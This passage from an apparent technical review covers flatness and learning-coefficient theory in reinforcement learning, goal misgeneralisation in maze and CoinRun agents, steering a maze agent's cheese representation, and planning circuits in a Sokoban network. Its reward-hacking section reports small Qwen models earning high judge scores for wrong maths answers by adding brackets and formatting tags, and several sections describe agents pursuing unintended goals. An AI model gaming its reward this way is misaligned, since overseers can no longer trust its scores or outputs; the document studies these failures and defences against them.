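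Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret and examples with episodes. The extended formula predicts that learning should jump from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, as the mouse's did. It could also explain goal misgeneralisation. If the cheese were always in the corner during training, a simpler policy of going to the corner would lose no reward, so it would keep its advantage over seeking the cheese however long training lasted.

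### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it. The procedure that Lau and colleagues developed starts from the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the trained weights and some random noise. The estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

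With n = 10,000, the first factor is about 1,086. If the loss is 0.100 at the trained weights and averages 0.112 at the sampled ones, the estimate is about 13.

The researcher must measure the loss again for each sampled set of weights, so the estimate depends on the data used. For an agent, the data are episodes of play, and Elliott and colleagues' formula lets the researcher reuse episodes that a different policy produced. Each episode's contribution is multiplied by the probability that the new policy would choose the same actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the old policy chose two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the new one would choose them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the episode counts (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2.88 times.

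Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on networks without ReLUs or other nonlinear units, for which the true λ is known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. For ordinary networks the true value is unknown, and they recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

### What the theorem covers

Elliott and colleagues proved their formula for an idealised learner that spreads probability over all possible weights. Ordinary training instead adjusts a single set of weights in small steps, and they describe the relation between the two as an open problem. The theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds for the mouse, whose moves have no random outcomes. For suboptimal policies, such as the mouse's first two, the proof needs a further condition that researchers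 must check case by case.

A rough calculation suggests that the formula does not predict when training will switch policies. The layout of the room implies that the second policy has a regret of about 0.37, and its λ is about 203 lower than the third policy's. The idealised learner should therefore switch after about 4,600 episodes. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse had not reached the third policy after 2,000 updates, each on a batch of episodes. Unless the batches held only one or two episodes, training switched later than the formula implies. Gradient descent may take time to find a path from one policy to the next, and the estimates of λ may be inaccurate in absolute terms.

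The evidence comes from one small environment. Elliott and colleagues measured λ over 25 runs at the settings that most often produced both transitions. At some other settings, the mouse went straight from the first policy to the third.

### Flat reward and disturbed agents

A small change in an agent's weights usually changes its actions slightly. So if the reward hardly falls when the weights change, it may also hardly fall when something else disturbs the actions. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) tested this idea by adding sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to PPO.

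SAM minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes an update there, and applies it to the original weights. Suppose the loss is 0.05 + 50d² at distance d from one solution and 0.06 + d² at distance d from another. Ordinary training favours the first solution because its loss is lower. Within a distance of 0.05, however, the worst loss is 0.175 for the first and 0.0625 for the second, so SAM favours the second.

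In a simple navigation task, PPO learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between two obstacles. PPO with SAM learned to keep a safer distance from them. Lee and Yoon then trained agents on three simulated robots and disturbed them in several ways. They also tested RARL, which trains an agent against an adversary that disturbs it. The table shows the average reward before and after each disturbance, over five training runs.

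| Disturbance | Robot | PPO | RARL | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in actions | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Random noise in actions | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Random noise in actions | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
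| Torso 20% heavier | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| Torso 20% heavier | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |

Noise in the actions reduced PPO's reward by between 54% and 88%, and that of PPO with SAM by between 24% and 60%. SAM also helped against noise in the rewards during training. In Walker2d, this noise lowered the final score by 54% for PPO and by 17% for PPO with SAM. When the ground was 12% more slippery, reward in Hopper fell by 49% with PPO and by 22% with PPO and SAM.

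SAM's advantage over RARL is smaller. RARL handled the heavier torso almost as well, and it lost fewer points than SAM under action noise in Hopper. The comparison is also uncertain because RARL has two different scores, 4,996 and 6,561, for the same undisturbed HalfCheetah task.

Lee and Yoon confirmed that SAM made the reward flatter. The largest curvature fell from 15,193 to 276 in HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 in Walker2d and from 131 to 81 in Hopper. This does not show that flatness caused the robustness, since SAM also raised the reward when there was no disturbance and may have changed the policies in other ways.

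Their mathematical argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They start from a policy whose reward stays constant for all weight changes up to size E, and call Δ the largest disturbance to the actions that leaves the reward unchanged. Their result is

Δ ≤ (sensitivity of the actions to the weights) × E + smaller terms

This inequality puts an upper limit on Δ, but guaranteeing robustness would require a lower limit. The inequality doesn't provide one, since it still holds if Δ is close to zero.

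A more direct test is to compare many agents and see whether the flatter ones are more robust. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) trained PPO agents to control chaotic systems, with ten agents at each of five settings of a bonus for random actions. Agents trained with the bonus coped better with noisy observations, and measures of weight size and flatness helped to account for the difference. The paper measured flatness by how sensitive the action probabilities were to the weights, rather than by the curvature of the reward.

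### Flatness against reward hacking

Language models learn from imperfect rewards, such as scores from another model, and can exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. This is called reward hacking. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving too far from the original model but also limits how much it can learn.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced it with a penalty on steepness:

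objective = reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the reward changes with the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If a judge gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers that are about equally good, at least one score must be wrong. Sharp peaks in the reward are therefore likely to be errors, and the penalty steers training away from them.

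Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, with another small language model as the judge. Although the judge had the correct answers, the models trained without a penalty learned to get high scores for wrong answers by adding brackets and formatting tags. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
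|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The results for the smaller model are averages over three runs. The gradient penalty adds little to the training time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the weights.

They also measured the link between flatness and accurate rewards. While training a model to summarise text, they tracked the length of the gradient, the largest fall in reward under 32 random weight changes, and the reward model's error on the current summaries. After an initial rise, the gradient shrank, and the other two measures fell with it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward can be both flat and wrong. If a judge scores every long answer highly, for example, the penalty would not discourage long answers and might even favour them.

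Image generators show a similar effect. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that flattening the reward with respect to both the images and the weights worked best against reward hacking.

### Flatness in training language models to reason

Training a model on problems with checkable answers often improves its first attempt but narrows the range of solutions it tries. With enough attempts, the original model can solve more problems than the trained one. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, added sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to this kind of training to preserve the less common correct solutions.

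On five sets of maths problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved 15.6% of problems on a single attempt after standard training and 15.2% after training with SAM. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 64.8% after standard training and 67.3% after SAM. After standard training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of problems that the original model could solve, but it could solve 5.4% that the original could not. With SAM, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%.

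Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training algorithms and two models. SAM raised the 256-attempt score by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all six cases, but with three runs per setting, the confidence intervals always overlapped. Their method also smooths the gradients and adjusts the size of the weight change to each problem's difficulty, so flatness may not account for the whole gain.

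### The rescaling objection

As in the corridor policy, rescaling a network's weights can change its measured flatness without changing its behaviour. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, computes b × max(0, a × input) and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss near the solution is (ab − 1)². The network computes the same function at a = b = 1 as at a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the largest curvature is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second.

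Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume of good weights at a fixed tolerance is infinite around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because the weights can be rescaled without limit while the network's outputs stay the same. All minima are equally flat by this measure, so it can't distinguish between them.

One remedy is to make each weight change proportional to the weight's size. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying the curvature for each pair of weights by the sizes of both weights. In the two-weight example, the largest corrected curvature is 4 at both points.

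The local learning coefficient avoids the problem because it measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, and rescaling does not alter that rate. In the example, λ is 1/2 at both points. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. Two networks that behave identically can still have different values of λ if no such change connects them. In Elliott and colleagues' runs, the estimated λ gradually fell during the third policy, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. They attribute the fall to the network representing the same policy in simpler ways as training continued.

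Other methods compare policies by their behaviour. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for policies whose reward stays high when their action probabilities change slightly, so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Rescaling does not change action probabilities, so it cannot affect this kind of flatness.

The objection applies to Lee and Yoon's curvature figures if their networks used ReLUs, because the figures aren't corrected for rescaling. It does not affect their robustness results, which come from running the agents.

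### Sharp solutions that generalise well

Correcting for rescaling does not make flatness a reliable sign of generalisation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They measured sharpness in three ways, two of which correct for rescaling. The classifiers trained with these techniques often had sharper solutions, yet they were more accurate on new images and more robust to corrupted ones. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions, often led to sharper ones. Among the classifiers trained without any of the techniques, flatter solutions did generalise better.

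Their explanation is that some tasks require a sharp solution. Suppose a classifier must separate numbers below 0.5 from numbers above it. If the nearest examples are 0.4 and 0.6, its threshold can move by almost 0.1 without causing an error, but if they are 0.49 and 0.51, it can move by less than 0.01. The second solution is sharper because the task requires more precision, even if both classifiers are always right.

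Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness explains generalisation better when combined with a measure of complexity. They compared pairs of image classifiers in which one was both flatter and simpler than the other, and counted how often it generalised worse. With suitable measures, this happened rarely in most of their settings. Sharpness worked better when they measured it with larger weight changes, and complexity was most reliable when they measured it from the network's outputs. They also point out that penalising a quantity can improve training even if that quantity does not predict which networks generalise. SAM may therefore be useful even where measured flatness predicts generalisation poorly.

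The local learning coefficient, λ, needs similar care because a lower value doesn't always mean a better policy. When Lau and colleagues varied the training settings of an image classifier, the settings that gave a lower λ also gave higher accuracy on new images. But most of those classifiers fitted their training data almost perfectly, so their loss terms in the free energy formula were nearly equal. The mouse's three policies, in contrast, differ greatly in regret. The best one has the highest λ, and the one with the lowest λ ignores the cheese.

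## Locating and redirecting the goal of a maze-solving agent

An agent can earn high reward and withstand disturbances while pursuing a goal its trainers did not intend, and its behaviour may reveal this only after conditions change. Researchers examined the network of one such agent, a simulated mouse trained to reach cheese in a maze, and found activations that track the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing these activations.

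### Learning the place instead of the object

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly.

A CoinRun agent trained with the coin in its usual place at the far right usually ran past the coin to the end of the level when the coin was moved to random positions. A mouse agent trained in mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. A third agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, went to a yellow gem 89% of the time when given a choice between the gem and a red line.

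Behaviour alone can leave the learned goal unclear. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or seeking the wall at the end. PPO trains the policy alongside a critic, which estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest next to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

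### Why training reward cannot separate the two goals

The coin and the door in the corridor example always coincided during training, so following either earned the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) generalises this by defining a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such levels never penalises an agent for pursuing the unintended goal optimally.

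Including a few training levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese rather than the corner. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that 1% of training levels are of this kind. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return, which imperfect training may not correct. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later levels, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.8 in each of them, the same mouse loses more than 0.72 on average.

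This argument shows only which outcomes training permits, so it can't predict which one will occur. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed choosing training levels by regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so an adversary seeking high regret will supply more of those levels. They proved that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any later mix of the same levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The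 approach also needs a training environment that can produce levels that expose the wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them.

### Predicting where the mouse will go

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The mouse's network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese lay somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

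The researchers first tried to predict this choice without looking inside the network. They used 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not seen:

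- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The first mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

Mini and colleagues conclude from the third distance that visual closeness helps to trigger cheese-seeking, since a mouse that simply maximised reward would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not how close it looks. The evidence for this is weak. Dropping the third distance lowered accuracy only to 81.7%. When they fitted the same regression to 13 mice trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the coefficient for the third distance was zero in three mice and had the opposite sign to the one expected in another. The coefficients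 for the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with one value for each part of the image. A layer about halfway through the mouse's network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues examined these channels while moving the cheese, and found 11 whose positive values moved with it.

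One experiment tested whether these channels affect behaviour through the cheese's location by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

They also ran a control with 11 other channels chosen at random. The table shows the change in the mouse's action probabilities, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes.

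| Channels replaced | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Matching the cheese's location changed the effect of replacing activations only for the cheese-tracking channels. Even there, replacements with a matching location had 70% as much effect as those with a random location, so these channels must carry other information that the mouse uses. Mini and colleagues add that they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour.

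### Moving the target

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, a false value should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5 at every step. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position.

They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the target. Over all the open squares of 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. These scores are averages per step, not rates of reaching the target. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole route only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695, though it could still arrive after a detour. The researchers removed the cheese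 for this measurement, so the scores do not measure how well they could redirect the mouse with the cheese present.

Control got worse with distance from the mouse's usual route, which runs from the bottom left to the top right. Real cheese placed on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

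### Subtracting the cheese

The second kind of intervention was an early use of activation steering. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, both with and without cheese in the maze. The "cheese vector" is the activations with cheese minus those without, and they subtracted it from the network's activations at every step. At the starting square, this restores the activations of the maze without cheese, but it isn't guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

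Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it did not push the mouse away. If each vector turned a desire up or down, both adding and subtracting it should have had an effect.

The original blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports a control in which adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network. A vector from one maze usually failed in another, unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese. Subtracting it therefore seems mainly to hide cheese at a particular location, and does not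 remove a general attraction to cheese.

### What the weights add

All of this evidence comes from activations. Mini and colleagues found the channels by looking at activations, and none of their interventions changed the network's weights.

An activation that tracks the cheese may only record where the cheese is, without affecting where the mouse goes. The door-follower and the coin-follower in the corridor both receive the coin's position, but their weights use it differently. In the maze network, the weights after channel 55 determine whether a positive value in that channel attracts the mouse, repels it or has no effect. The interventions show that it often attracts the mouse. Tracing those weights could explain how it does so and why the attraction is weaker away from the mouse's usual route.

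A follow-up post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined a part of the same network closer to the output. In the last convolutional layer, a high total activation in channel 121 makes the mouse go up, and a high total in channel 73 makes it go right. When channel 73 was high at a decision square and the cheese was in its training region, going right led to the cheese in 98% of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, going right led to it in only 33% of mazes, but the mouse still went right in 98%. The final layers respond to channel 73 in the same way in both cases, so the fault lies at least partly in the computation that sets the channel's value.

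Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is not a general fix, because the cheese was in the bottom-right corner of all 1,000 mazes, and going up rarely helps the mouse get there. Zeroing every weight that connects channel 121 to the next layer would make the change permanent.

### Modules that a weight edit can switch off

Another approach is to train the network so that its weights are easier to interpret. In *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained PPO agents to reach a goal in a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving balls. They gave each neuron a position and penalised every weight in proportion to its size and the distance it spanned. During training, they also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this lowered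 the total penalty.

With a strong enough penalty, the later layers of the policy split into two modules with few connections between them. Soligo and colleagues found the modules from the weights alone. They built a matrix of the connection strengths between all pairs of neurons, computed its second eigenvector, which gives one number per neuron, and divided the neurons at the largest gap between these numbers. They then disabled one module by setting all its weights and biases to −5 before running the agent.

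| Network | Left | Right | Up | Down | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 25% | 24% | 24% | 0.688 |
| First module disabled | 0% | 0% | 49% | 51% | 0.151 |
| Second module disabled | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0.176 |

One module controls horizontal moves and the other vertical moves. If each module includes the output units for its own moves, the edit would remove those moves whatever the rest of the module computed. A more informative result is that the remaining moves failed no more often than before (8%, compared with 9% to 11%). Comparing this rate with that of an agent choosing randomly between the two remaining moves would show how much skill it reflects.

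The modules reduced average return by 13.7% at the penalty where they first appeared in some training runs, and by 20.6% at the penalty that produced them in every run. The method also shows how the agent divides up its movements, not what goal it pursues. By contrast, nobody designed the maze network to be readable, and its information about the cheese is spread over at least 11 channels.

### A goal or a bundle of habits

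The follow-up post on the maze network suggests that many components each make the mouse more likely to move in a particular direction, and the final layers add up these effects. On this view, the mouse may act on habits that usually lead to cheese in the training mazes, without having a single goal.

Some definitions of goal-directedness depend only on behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it, then keeps the policy that best predicts the agent. The score is the improvement over guessing uniformly. For a mouse at a single fork, it is 1 bit if the mouse always turns towards the cheese, 0.53 bits if it does so 90% of the time and 0 if it does so half the time. The goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the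 corner get the same score if the cheese is always in the corner.

Langosco and colleagues used a different test, which compares a path's probability if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location from anywhere had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that had memorised a single route and acted randomly elsewhere. The method is hard to apply to larger environments because it requires checking every possible goal.

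Evidence from inside a network can distinguish agents that these tests would treat alike. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, and trained a second policy to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. Given the game image, the second policy asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was out of view. Given only the agent's last hidden layer, it asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than with it out of view (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent does not represent the coin, although earlier layers might still do so. The maze network does represent the cheese, so it has a goal representation that can be redirected.

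A representation of the target that the agent uses from many positions would be part of good internal evidence for a goal. Moving the represented target should make the agent find a new route, even if that route first leads away from the target. An agent with only a habit of going up and right would not adapt in this way. The maze network adapts in some places but not in others, so it seems to fall somewhere between having a goal and following a habit. A representation of the route itself would be stronger evidence, and researchers have looked for one in an agent that plays Sokoban.

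Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that seeks cheese might only be seeking something yellow, and one could test endless distinctions like this. Different networks can also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Other classifiers, trained to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, did no better than chance.

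After training on many more examples, Atkinson's weight-reading network did recover what classifiers had learned, so the experiment does not show that weights lack this information. The conceptual objection is stronger, but it bears more on how precisely we can describe a goal than on whether the description is useful. We can test the prediction that the mouse will go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, whether or not it has a goal in some deeper sense.

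### Behavioural and internal measures in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared both kinds of measure in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. But when the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

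Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that predicts from the model's activations what each square contains. It was right for about 70% of squares, and its predicted goal position was on average less than two steps from the true one. They treat the resulting decoded map as the model's beliefs about the grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

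In an open grid, about half of the mistakes would also be optimal on a map with the goal in an unrelated place, because two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given goal. With the decoded map, the share was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the most maze-like ones, where fewer moves are optimal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (87% against 83%). The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

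Interventions had weaker effects than in the maze network. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choice of action only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions from which the probe had decoded the map had no effect, so the model may not use the information there to choose its moves.

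## Reading a planning procedure in the weights of a Sokoban agent

The interventions on the maze agent changed its destination. In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found a representation of the route itself and traced in the weights much of the procedure that builds it.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. Standard levels are 10 by 10 squares, including the border walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 for every step.

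Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. The network is recurrent, so activations carry over between ticks and between moves. A final, fully connected part converts the activations into a choice of move.

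The DRC learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and nothing in its design makes it plan. It has no explicit model of the game, unlike programs such as MuZero, which use one to search through the consequences of possible moves.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights on 900,000 levels. They gave it thinking time by showing it the opening position six times without carrying out the moves it chose. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work, describes a level that the agent solved with the thinking time but made unsolvable without it.

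When the agent had no extra time, it often walked in circles before pushing a box. Its plan, decoded from its activations, changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. The agent seems to have learned to delay moves it can't undo while it keeps computing. But a large set of learned habits might also work better with more computation, so behaviour alone can't establish that the network plans.

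### Decoding and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside another DRC(3,3) network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on that evaluation.

For each square of the board, they used a probe to predict from the activations the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer, the probe multiplies the square's 32 activations by 32 learned numbers and adds the products. It then picks the answer with the highest total. It did far better than the same kind of probe given the board itself instead of the activations. Drawn as arrows, its answers mostly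 formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves better as the number of ticks increased.

To test whether the agent uses these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, leaving the network to supply the rest of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the range across the three layers.

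| Route the edit was meant to change | Vectors from trained probes | Vectors from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The 200 levels of each type came from rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels. Their edits changed the direction of a box's next push as intended in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures.

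They also looked for signs that the network compares the values of several plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. Probes can reveal a plan, but they don't show how the network produced it or what happened to the alternatives.

### The procedure in the weights

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They first watched all 96 channels during play to label them. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will later push a box right from there. There are 59 path channels, of which 20 track future box moves, 10 track future agent moves and 29 combine several directions. Another 8 channels hold the next move, 8 mark targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no label.

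Short-term path channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels represent later moves. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second box's move until the first box has passed, and the move then appears in the short-term channel. The channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead. Given one square where a move will happen and one where it will not, they rank the first higher more than 95% of the time.

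The weights between channels are arranged in 3-by-3 kernels. A kernel specifies how a channel's activation on one square affects that square and its neighbours in the next computation. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board, so a single kernel can act as a rule about how boxes move.

#### Starting and extending a path

The encoder, which processes the image of the board, starts the paths. It has no nonlinear units, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights with those of the following layer to get one 9 by 9 kernel from the image to each channel. For a box-right channel, this kernel activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, so paths start at both ends.

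Plan extension kernels then lengthen the paths one square at a time. Linear kernels continue a path in its current direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Turn kernels pass activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

A corridor of five squares shows the process in simplified form. The agent is at the left end, a box is on square 1, and the target is square 5. The agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The encoder adds 1 to the box-right channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, from which a push reaches the target. The extension kernel is (0.5, 0, 0.5), so at each tick a square receives half the value of each of its two neighbours. Values are limited to between −1 and 1. A negative input from the target cancels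 the activation that would otherwise spread to square 5.

| Tick | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |

At tick 2, for instance, square 2 gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The two ends of the path meet after one tick, whereas a path that started only at the box would need three ticks to reach square 4.

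The real network can pass activation along about nine times per move, because it runs its three layers for three ticks. Planning a long path can therefore take several moves, which helps explain why thinking time matters. In 2024, the researchers found that thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels, but only from 99.3% to 99.7% on the easiest set.

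#### Pruning and choosing

If square 5 is a wall instead of a target, the encoder adds −1 there and nothing on square 4. The same kernel carries the negative value back along the corridor. Whatever values the five squares had before, they settle at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, so the far end of the path disappears. In the real network, this weakening can reach back to an earlier junction, where a different direction then replaces the original one. The kernels that extend a path therefore also let the network backtrack.

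Two good routes may also leave the same square in different directions. The short-term channels for different directions weaken each other through negative weights. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each loses half of the other's value at every tick. They become 0.35 and 0.2, then 0.25 and 0.025, and then "right" falls to zero. A small initial advantage is enough to settle the choice. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so they can keep a different move for later.

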